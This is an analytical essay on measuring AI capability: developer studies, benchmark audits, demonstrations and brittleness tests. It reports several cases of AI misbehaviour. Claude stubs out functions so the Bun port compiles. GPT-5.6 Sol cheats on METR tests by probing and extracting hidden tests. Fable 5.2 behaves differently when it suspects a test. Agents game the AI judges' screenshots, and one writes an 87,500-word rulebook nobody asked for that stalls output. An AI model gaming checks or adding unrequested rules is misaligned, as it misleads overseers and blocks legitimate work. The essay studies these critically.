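T₁ is the average time for tasks on which developers could use AI, and T₀ is the average for tasks on which they couldn't. A negative S means that AI saved time. After adjusting for each task's forecast difficulty, the researchers found that S was +19%, meaning that developers took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

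Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also had to spend time prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing what it wrote. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also said the model lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, like the developer's knowledge of the old bookings in the invented example.

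This slowdown is weak evidence against general intelligence, because a brilliant new colleague might also slow down someone who had known a project for five years. The developers' mistaken estimates are more relevant. They had done the work and reported their own times, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped at all. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. This is a reason to be similarly cautious about an observer's impression after an afternoon of coding with a model.

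In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no effect.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, the kind where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble estimating how long a task took. METR therefore calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup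 had grown.

Surveys avoid some of these problems but rely on people's own estimates. In another study, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

### More code and more software

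Company records show larger effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target, in June 2025, to double output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been made part of it.

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The pull requests also grew larger, so developers weren't just splitting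 the same work into smaller pieces.

The gain after adopting AI was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the slowdown among METR's developers, who worked on large, mature projects.

By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown much faster than the number of human reviewers. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Software now reviewed most pull requests automatically.

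When people reviewed nearly every change, a merged change had usually satisfied another person. That is less often true now, so a merged change is weaker evidence of good work by the model. But the share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching fewer serious mistakes than people assumed, or perhaps the damage hasn't shown up yet. As He and colleagues warn, their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

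Volunteers and companies that publish their code have also been reviewing AI's work lightly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may depend on who uses AI rather than on AI itself.

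Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete code as a person types, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

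| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines code from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. For one stage, with equal weights for simplicity, that gives:

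$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Y is the output of the stage, A is the amount of code coming in and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, output rises by only 26%, and even unlimited code would not raise it further.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

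People are still a bottleneck in software development, which is weak evidence that models can't do everything a software team does. Companies might keep people in charge even if models could do all the work, because they want someone to be accountable or because organisations change slowly.

### The Bun port

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner gave models a much larger job. He had created Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, in a language called Zig. Many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, which another language, Rust, can often detect before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, a job he thought would take a small team a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had bought Bun, so he had an interest in the project's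 success.

Sumner made the main decisions. He chose Rust, decided to translate everything at once and kept the program's structure. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files before translating all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied their corrections. The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked yet. Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked on them at once.

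Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. Soon after the translation started, some copies of Claude disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but were useless. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, and Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject code that needed such comments.

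He also had a test suite with about a million checks, which worked with either version of Bun because it was written in a third language. The port was unusually well defined because the old program showed what the new one should do and the tests could check whether it did.

Claude still did more than swap one language's words for another's. In one case, its translation gave a software library an object to close later but released the object's memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible. A reviewing copy of Claude that saw only the change worked out that the library would use the released memory and then try to release it again. The code didn't state this, so the copy had to infer it, and that kind of inference is part of understanding a program.

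Sumner reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of the tool and found a newer version of Bun than any on the project's public release page, which supports Sumner's account. The port is strong evidence that models can keep a very large program consistent when its correct behaviour is already known, but much weaker evidence that they can decide what a new program should do.

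### Time horizons and cheating

METR also tests models on programming tasks without a human partner and summarises the results as a *time horizon*. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. The number doesn't measure how long the model can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains.

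A model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough for many purposes, so an 80% horizon is often more useful. It is shorter, because models do better on shorter tasks. A simple curve shows how much shorter it can be:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. P(t) is 80% when t equals h divided by 4^{1/β}, which is the 80% horizon. This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. With a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, these invented values of β would give 80% horizons of about 2.8 hours and 42 minutes.

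Someone who can quickly check a model's work may find 50% reliability very useful, because they can discard the failures and try again, while others have no way to tell which results are good. People's opinions of the same model may therefore depend heavily on how well they can judge its work.

The 11.3-hour time horizon is METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating attempts count as failures. METR normally counts them that way, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If they counted as successes, the estimate would be about 270 hours. In its June evaluation, METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. eWeek reports that the model sometimes submitted unfinished work to find out what the hidden tests were, and once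 extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer.

That figure is far beyond the range of the tasks METR used. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and that METR considers measurements at that length unreliable. The lower figure is uncertain too, because it depends on METR detecting the cheating, and because a model that tried to cheat on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

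Extracting hidden source code takes skill, so cheating is some evidence of ability, though not of the ability the task was meant to measure. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can encourage cheating as well as honest solutions, because either earns the same reward if it passes. Test results alone may not be enough to tell the two apart, so someone has to look at how the model passed.

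## What a demonstration can prove and what a benchmark can prove

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, one of its engineers asked the model to build a prototype operating system. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that more than 1,000 agents, each working on part of the job, wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and that the finished system boots.

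A report that a language model built a working operating system describes a demonstration, meaning a chosen example of a system performing a task before an observer. If the report is accurate, the demonstration is also an *existence proof*. It shows that the model did this at least once, so the claim that no language model could do it is false. But one success doesn't show how many of the next hundred such projects would succeed. Estimating that requires counting the failures too.

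A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on many systems to estimate how often each one succeeds. General intelligence depends more on how often a system succeeds at a task than on whether it can succeed at all, because a system that managed each of a thousand tasks once in a hundred attempts wouldn't match an adult at any of them.

### How a weak system can look strong

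Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
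| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If a system fails 19 times out of 20, a presenter who tries it 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one success to show.

If a strong system succeeds on 80% of attempts and a weak one on 5%, the strong system is 16 times as likely to succeed when an observer names the task in advance and allows one attempt. If a presenter instead makes 50 attempts in private and shows the best, the strong system is practically certain to produce a success and the weak one has a 92% chance, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.08. The observer may see exactly the same thing on the screen in both cases, but an observer who began with a 10% probability that the system was the strong one should go to 64% in the first case and about 11% in the second.

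The number k includes every attempt that could have become the demonstration, even attempts at other tasks or by other people. Outsiders rarely know k. *The Fabled Fable 5*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, is unusually open about its failed attempts. Its author asked Fable 5, an earlier model, to react to a draft in a way that would impress readers, got "slop", and had to coax the model before getting something usable to print. A reader who saw only the final version would have overestimated the model.

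The formula is only a rough guide because attempts are rarely independent. A model may make the same mistake every time, so extra attempts may help less than the table indicates. Feedback from the user between attempts makes later ones more likely to succeed, but some of the credit then belongs to the user.

A short series of successes is better evidence than a single success, but it is still consistent with a wide range of success rates. A system that succeeds 74% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

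### The "Sparks" study of GPT-4

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of GPT-4. They relied heavily on demonstrations to argue that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete AGI.

Bubeck and colleagues made up new tasks because, as Roland explains in an essay on the study, a model trained on much of the internet has probably processed the standard benchmarks too and may score well from memory. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes the new tasks as covering mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

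Wollowski's (2024) lecture slides on the study, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, reproduce one of the prompts, which was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4's answer began with laying the book flat and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, which would spread the weight of whatever came next. Probably nobody had published instructions for stacking these particular objects, so the answer is hard to explain as recall.

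New prompts also have drawbacks. They don't come with a scoring rule or other systems' results, and the people who invent them usually judge the answers too. *Against Spurious Sparks* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's tendency to see human qualities in objects. That tendency can affect someone's judgment of an answer about stacking eggs more easily than it can affect the marking of a multiple-choice question.

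Other researchers also couldn't repeat the experiments. In *A test of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls them "not reproducible" because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. OnMSFT reports that Microsoft said the public version was less capable than the one in the study. So an outsider who got a worse answer to the same prompt would have learned little about the original result.

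Gary Marcus, in Communications of the ACM, called the study a press release "masquerading as science". His more useful criticism was to ask whether a calculator or ELIZA might count as an early and incomplete AGI. If a system only has to be an early and incomplete version of AGI, it is hard to say what failure would refute the claim.

In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, the psychologist Lucy Cheke accepts that researchers can test how well a system does a particular task, but not that they can draw conclusions about its general abilities from that task. A person who does well on one test will usually do well on a similar one, but with the models of 2023, a small change to a test could turn an A into an F. Cheke's objection applies to benchmarks as much as to demonstrations, and it would still apply to a model that made no mistakes on the original test.

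The "Sparks" study gave good reason to think that one network could handle unfamiliar requests in many fields, which many people had doubted. It could not show how reliably GPT-4 handled them.

### Ten problems that were not open

A presenter can also wrongly believe that a task is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. A proof of any truly open Erdős problem would have been hard to explain as recall.

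Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that Weil had badly misrepresented the result. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved these problems. Weil deleted his post. Bubeck, who had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI and had also promoted the result, accepted that the model had only found solutions in the literature, but said this was hard.

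He had a point, because a paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős or using the same terms, and a search that finds it is valuable. But finding a proof is a different ability from inventing one, and only inventing one would have supported the original claim. It took an expert on these problems to notice the difference.

Models have since produced correct proofs for some Erdős problems that really were open, as Marcus and his co-authors accept in their reply to the *Nature* comment. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks these results mostly come from rapidly searching, recombining and varying existing techniques. A proof of an open problem may therefore still depend on methods that appeared many times in the model's training data. This doesn't make the proofs unimpressive, since mathematicians often work that way too.

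### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark reduces the selection problem because the testers can't drop the tasks that go badly. With enough tasks, the score is also fairly precise. If a system's true success rate is p and the benchmark has n independent tasks, the typical error due to chance is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of this kind, its score on a set of 500 will typically be off by about 1.8 percentage points. This figure covers only random sampling error. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor list three other difficulties in evaluating language models: contamination, construct validity and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

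Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may be accurate as a count of correct answers but misleading as an estimate of how the model would do on new questions.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Examiners usually establish it for human candidates, but it may not hold for models. MIT Technology Review mentions that GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones, scored better than undergraduates on some tests of reasoning by analogy. Few people would conclude that GPT-3 was better at reasoning in general than the students were.

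Validity can also fail in the other direction. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays a report from Andon Labs, which runs the test, that Fable 5.2's results were disappointing. The model had read the paper about Vending-Bench and treated collapsing suppliers and complaining customers as traps set by the testers. It placed small orders without bulk discounts and paid 40% more for its stock. Some of this may be poor business sense, and Andon Labs also noticed memory problems. But a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, so the score is hard to interpret.

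Old benchmarks also stop being informative. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measures how well a benchmark separates the models of a given period:

$$D_j(t) = \mathrm{SD}\left(\{X_{ij} : |t_i - t| < \Delta\}\right)$$

D is the standard deviation (SD), or spread, of the scores X_ij on benchmark j among models i whose release dates t_i fall within Δ of date t. If three current models score 40, 60 and 80, D is 20 points. If they score 94, 95 and 96, D is 1 point and the benchmark is *saturated*. The remaining differences may then come from chance or from faulty questions. Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which can saturate a benchmark before models have fully acquired the ability it is meant to test.

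Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's puzzle tests, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% with a standard harness and 97.7% with its provider's harness. GPT-6 Astra's two scores also differ. The higher figure is relevant to a customer who will use the model with its provider's harness, but the standard harness is fairer for comparing models.

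Finally, companies choose which benchmarks to publicise. Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good, and each is equally likely to score higher on each of ten independent benchmarks. The new model will lead on at least three of them about 95% of the time, and its developer could publicise only those results.

Even honest charts may leave out what users care about. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi calls OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra "somewhat selected" and credits the model with solving extremely hard problems. But most of the user feedback he saw, which isn't a random sample either, was negative because the model was bad at working out what people wanted.

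### The SWE-bench audits

Two audits by OpenAI show how these problems combine. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports and feature requests in 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It passes if its version satisfies hidden tests, some of which check the fix while others check that everything else still works.

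OpenAI had tried hard to make SWE-bench Verified fair. Before publishing it in August 2024, the company had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped using the result. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting the score.

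The auditors looked at 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that were missing from the task description. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also covered two others. The remaining seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

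The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, and a broken test is a common reason for failing. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is still a lot when the best models fail only about 19%.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, for up to 15 turns per problem, for details they could only have learned in training. All three reproduced parts of the original human fixes or the problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash produced the task and the exact code change, including line numbers, from only a problem's identification number.

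These examples are also existence proofs. They show that each model had seen some of the problems in training, but not how much of its score came from memory. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve the problems they had seen.

Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, but the two effects don't simply cancel out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the information given. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced this parameter. The success was a sign of contamination, although it would have looked impressive to someone who saw only the result.

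OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer set with longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this set too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated them, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

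If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. This is possible because some tests accept incomplete solutions, a fault the human reviewers found in 9.4% of all tasks. A model may also guess an unstated requirement correctly, or remember it.

Despite the flaws the audit found, the models had almost certainly become much better at this kind of programming. Even if they had at first failed every broken task and later passed them all, that would account for only about 30 points of the 57-point rise, so the other 27 or so must have come from sound tasks. Contamination could explain part of those 27 points, but OpenAI found much less of it in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The 80.3% score is still not a reliable estimate of how often the models succeed.

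OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. But its audits are more believable because the contamination findings counted against its own models as well as its rivals', and because the second audit showed that OpenAI's own advice had been wrong.

### Failures are chosen too

People also choose which failures to share. In 2024, many people shared screenshots of Google's AI search summaries advising users to eat a small rock every day or use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. They also shared examples of chatbots stating that "strawberry" contained two Rs.

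Sarkar (2025) points out in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* that almost everyone who asked these questions wanted a funny answer to talk about rather than the information. Google said that before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat. There was little serious writing on the subject, and Google's system took its advice from a satirical article in *The Onion*.

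The selection formula also applies to failures, with the error rate in place of p. If a system gives an absurd answer to one question in 10,000, and 100,000 people each try once to provoke one, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above 99.99%. That answer may reach millions of people, while few people share the sensible ones. A viral failure therefore proves that the system can fail in this way, but shows very little about how often it does.

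Sarkar goes further and argues that such answers are in a sense *correct*, because they give people what they were really looking for, and that researchers should stop using them as examples of error. The first claim isn't convincing, because the answer about rocks was false whatever the reader wanted, and someone who asked sincerely could have received it too. Sarkar himself accepts that people may be misled when an answer is less obviously absurd. His advice to researchers is better, since they can look for failures systematically and don't need to rely on screenshots.

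A failed prompt may also reflect poor *elicitation*, meaning that the user didn't ask in a way that brought out an ability the system has. One of Sarkar's examples is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, which models of 2024 often got wrong. People reported getting the right answer by changing the wording slightly, and one writer found that asking the model to explain its reasoning helped. Settings can matter too, and AGI Friday advises readers to turn them all up to the maximum before dismissing a model.

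This defence has limits. Someone who tries twenty wordings and reports the one that worked is selecting again, and an ordinary user doesn't know in advance which wording to use. Needing a particular wording is also a weakness, because a person who can compare two decimals can usually do it however the question is put. This weakness is different from lacking the ability, so a fair test would report results with both ordinary prompts and the best prompts the testers could find.

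Selected failures also go out of date. Sarkar's examples are from 2024, and by that October people were sharing a screenshot of a model correctly counting the Rs in "strawberry".

### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most informative demonstrations of a recent model, because he chose hard tasks from very different fields. For his article in One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work that people can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most complete jobs. He concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", where "jagged" describes a system that is better than human experts at some things and worse than ordinary people at others.

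Mollick also asked for a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, said he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this plan. But he stopped the project before launch, so the trial shows that the model could plan a business but leaves open whether it could run one. The model estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

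Mollick also asked the model for original research. In its analysis, company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity did not change to match, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year PhD student. But it was 182 pages long, and the model had written some of its analysis plans after seeing earlier results, although Mollick had asked it to register them in advance. No human has fully checked the findings, so it is too early to count the paper as a success or a failure.

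The longest trial produced an odd example of a bad benchmark. According to a Chinese account, 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), Mollick had teams of agents build 3D worlds in code. They made 328 worlds in two days, but the quality varied and several teams had the same ideas. Mollick told them to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones.

The agents turned this into a contest in which each new version had to beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges on 12 fixed screenshots. The teams soon learned to improve only what appeared in those screenshots. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, which grew over 12 days into an 87,500-word manual that Mollick had not asked for. Output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. It recovered to more than 30 after Mollick had a separate team of agents review the process.

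The judges and critics had kept finding faults in individual worlds, but none of them asked whether the whole process still served its purpose. Mollick remarks that plenty of people build bureaucracies too, and he is right that this failure doesn't rule out general intelligence. It does show a gap that an hour-long demonstration would not have revealed.

Mollick's openness about such faults makes his successes more believable, since a presenter who wanted only to impress would have left them out. But his definition of AGI concerns *most* experts and *most* tasks, and a handful of projects can't show whether a model meets that standard. He chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself, and doesn't say whether he tried others and dropped them. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, an article on an earlier Fable model, Mollick (2026) explains that he chose some games as a more accessible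 and entertaining example because many of the most impressive results would interest only a few readers.

The label is not very informative either. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick applying "Jagged AGI" to o3 and Gemini 2.5 in April 2025, more than a year and a half earlier. The faults he describes have changed a great deal since, from simple errors to lapses of taste and judgement, so his account of them is more useful than the label.

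Few readers can check any of this for themselves. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time, so he had to assume that Mollick was honest. That assumption is reasonable, but even an honest report of the demonstration covers only selected examples.

### What makes a demonstration informative

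A demonstration doesn't have to become a benchmark to be good evidence. Four precautions help most:

1. Someone fixes the tasks, the prompts and the standard for success before the first attempt. Otherwise the presenter can keep whatever goes well and decide afterwards that it was the aim.
2. The presenter reports every attempt, including abandoned ones, along with the settings and any help that a person gave.
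3. Someone who knows the field checks whether the task is new. Anthropic says that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify, in 30 hours. According to 新智元, an earlier effort with human guidance had taken 11 days. A careful reader would want to know whether the agents could see the earlier version.
4. Someone without a stake in the result scores it, preferably without knowing which system or person produced the work. A computer can do this for a formal proof, but a business plan needs expert judges or actual customers.

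An observer can follow most of this advice in an afternoon. Suppose she writes down ten tasks, allows one attempt at each, and sees eight successes. Compare a strong system that succeeds at 80% of such tasks with a weak one that succeeds at 30%:

$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.3^8 \times 0.7^2} \approx 209$$

The result is about 209 times as probable from the strong system as from the weak one. If she told a friend only that the system had succeeded at least once, the friend's ratio would be about 1.03, because the weak system also has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

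The ratio of 209 is about success on tasks like the ten she wrote down. If all ten were short programs, she would have good evidence about the system's ability to write short programs. To learn about general intelligence, she would have to draw the tasks from very different fields and include some that she expected the system to fail.

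## Brittleness: failures after changes that should not matter

A good way to find tasks a model may fail is to take a task it does well and change a detail that should not matter. If performance drops sharply, the ability is *brittle*.

To show brittleness, a tester needs two versions of a task that are equally hard and require the same knowledge, and enough attempts at each to rule out chance. Otherwise, a wrong answer on the changed version may have another cause. The change may have made the task harder, as when a sum gets more digits. The model may lack necessary knowledge, in which case it should fail the original too. Or it may have made a random slip that it also sometimes makes on the original.

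In an old puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of them. The wolf will eat the goat if they are left together without the farmer, and the goat will eat the cabbage. To solve it, the farmer takes the goat across, returns alone, takes the wolf across, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage across, returns alone and fetches the goat.

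Now suppose that this wolf eats cabbages and never touches goats. A system that recalls the usual solution will take the goat first and leave the wolf with the cabbage. The correct first move is to take the cabbage, because the wolf and the goat are now safe together. The new solution is the old one with the goat and the cabbage swapped. It still takes seven crossings, so the new puzzle is no harder.

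If a model solved the usual version of a puzzle in 19 of 20 attempts and an altered version in 6 of 20, chance, difficulty or lack of knowledge could hardly explain the gap. The likely explanation would be that the model succeeded partly because the usual version was familiar.

### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tests of this kind by changing a rule in tasks that the models of the time did well, while keeping the general method the same. One test replaced ordinary addition with addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 10 comes right after 8. The sum 35 + 48 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 5 and 8 make one nine with four left over. Anyone who understands carrying can work out both. Other tests used a version of Python that numbers lists from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard on which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

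A model might fail such a test just because it had missed the new rule, so the researchers added simple comprehension checks. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Familiarity with a base seemed to matter more than its closeness to base 10. All four models in the study added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed GPT-4's accuracy gap with base 10, but the gap remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16.

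Still, the models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and those that did well on the usual version tended to do well on the altered one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. They also admit that the two versions may not be equally hard. For example, a musician who has to name a note of a tune in an unfamiliar key may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes an extra step.

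### Changing names, numbers and clauses

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Across the 25 models tested, new names affected performance less than new numbers did.

The scores also varied between versions. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. Chance alone could produce this gap, though Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it as a sign of fragile reasoning. A system with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 such sets. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made a similar statistical objection in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations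 of Language Models* (2025).

Twenty-one of the 25 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, which is harder to dismiss as chance. If each model had been equally likely to do better or worse, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 times. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier, most of the models would have done better on them. Contamination is another possible explanation. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, showed a negligible drop.

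The researchers also lengthened some problems. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. In the longest version, the price falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25% discount, so the same call costs $18. Accuracy fell as clauses were added, but the drop isn't brittleness, because the longer problems require more work.

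*Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure that work. It represents a calculation as a circuit of additions and multiplications, with numbers as inputs. The circuit's size is its number of connections, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the answer. Changing the numbers in the phone problem leaves both the same, but adding a third price raises the size from 6 to 10 and the depth from 2 to 3.

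Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result by adding clauses that don't change the calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered the score of every model tested, Phi-3-mini's by more than 65%.

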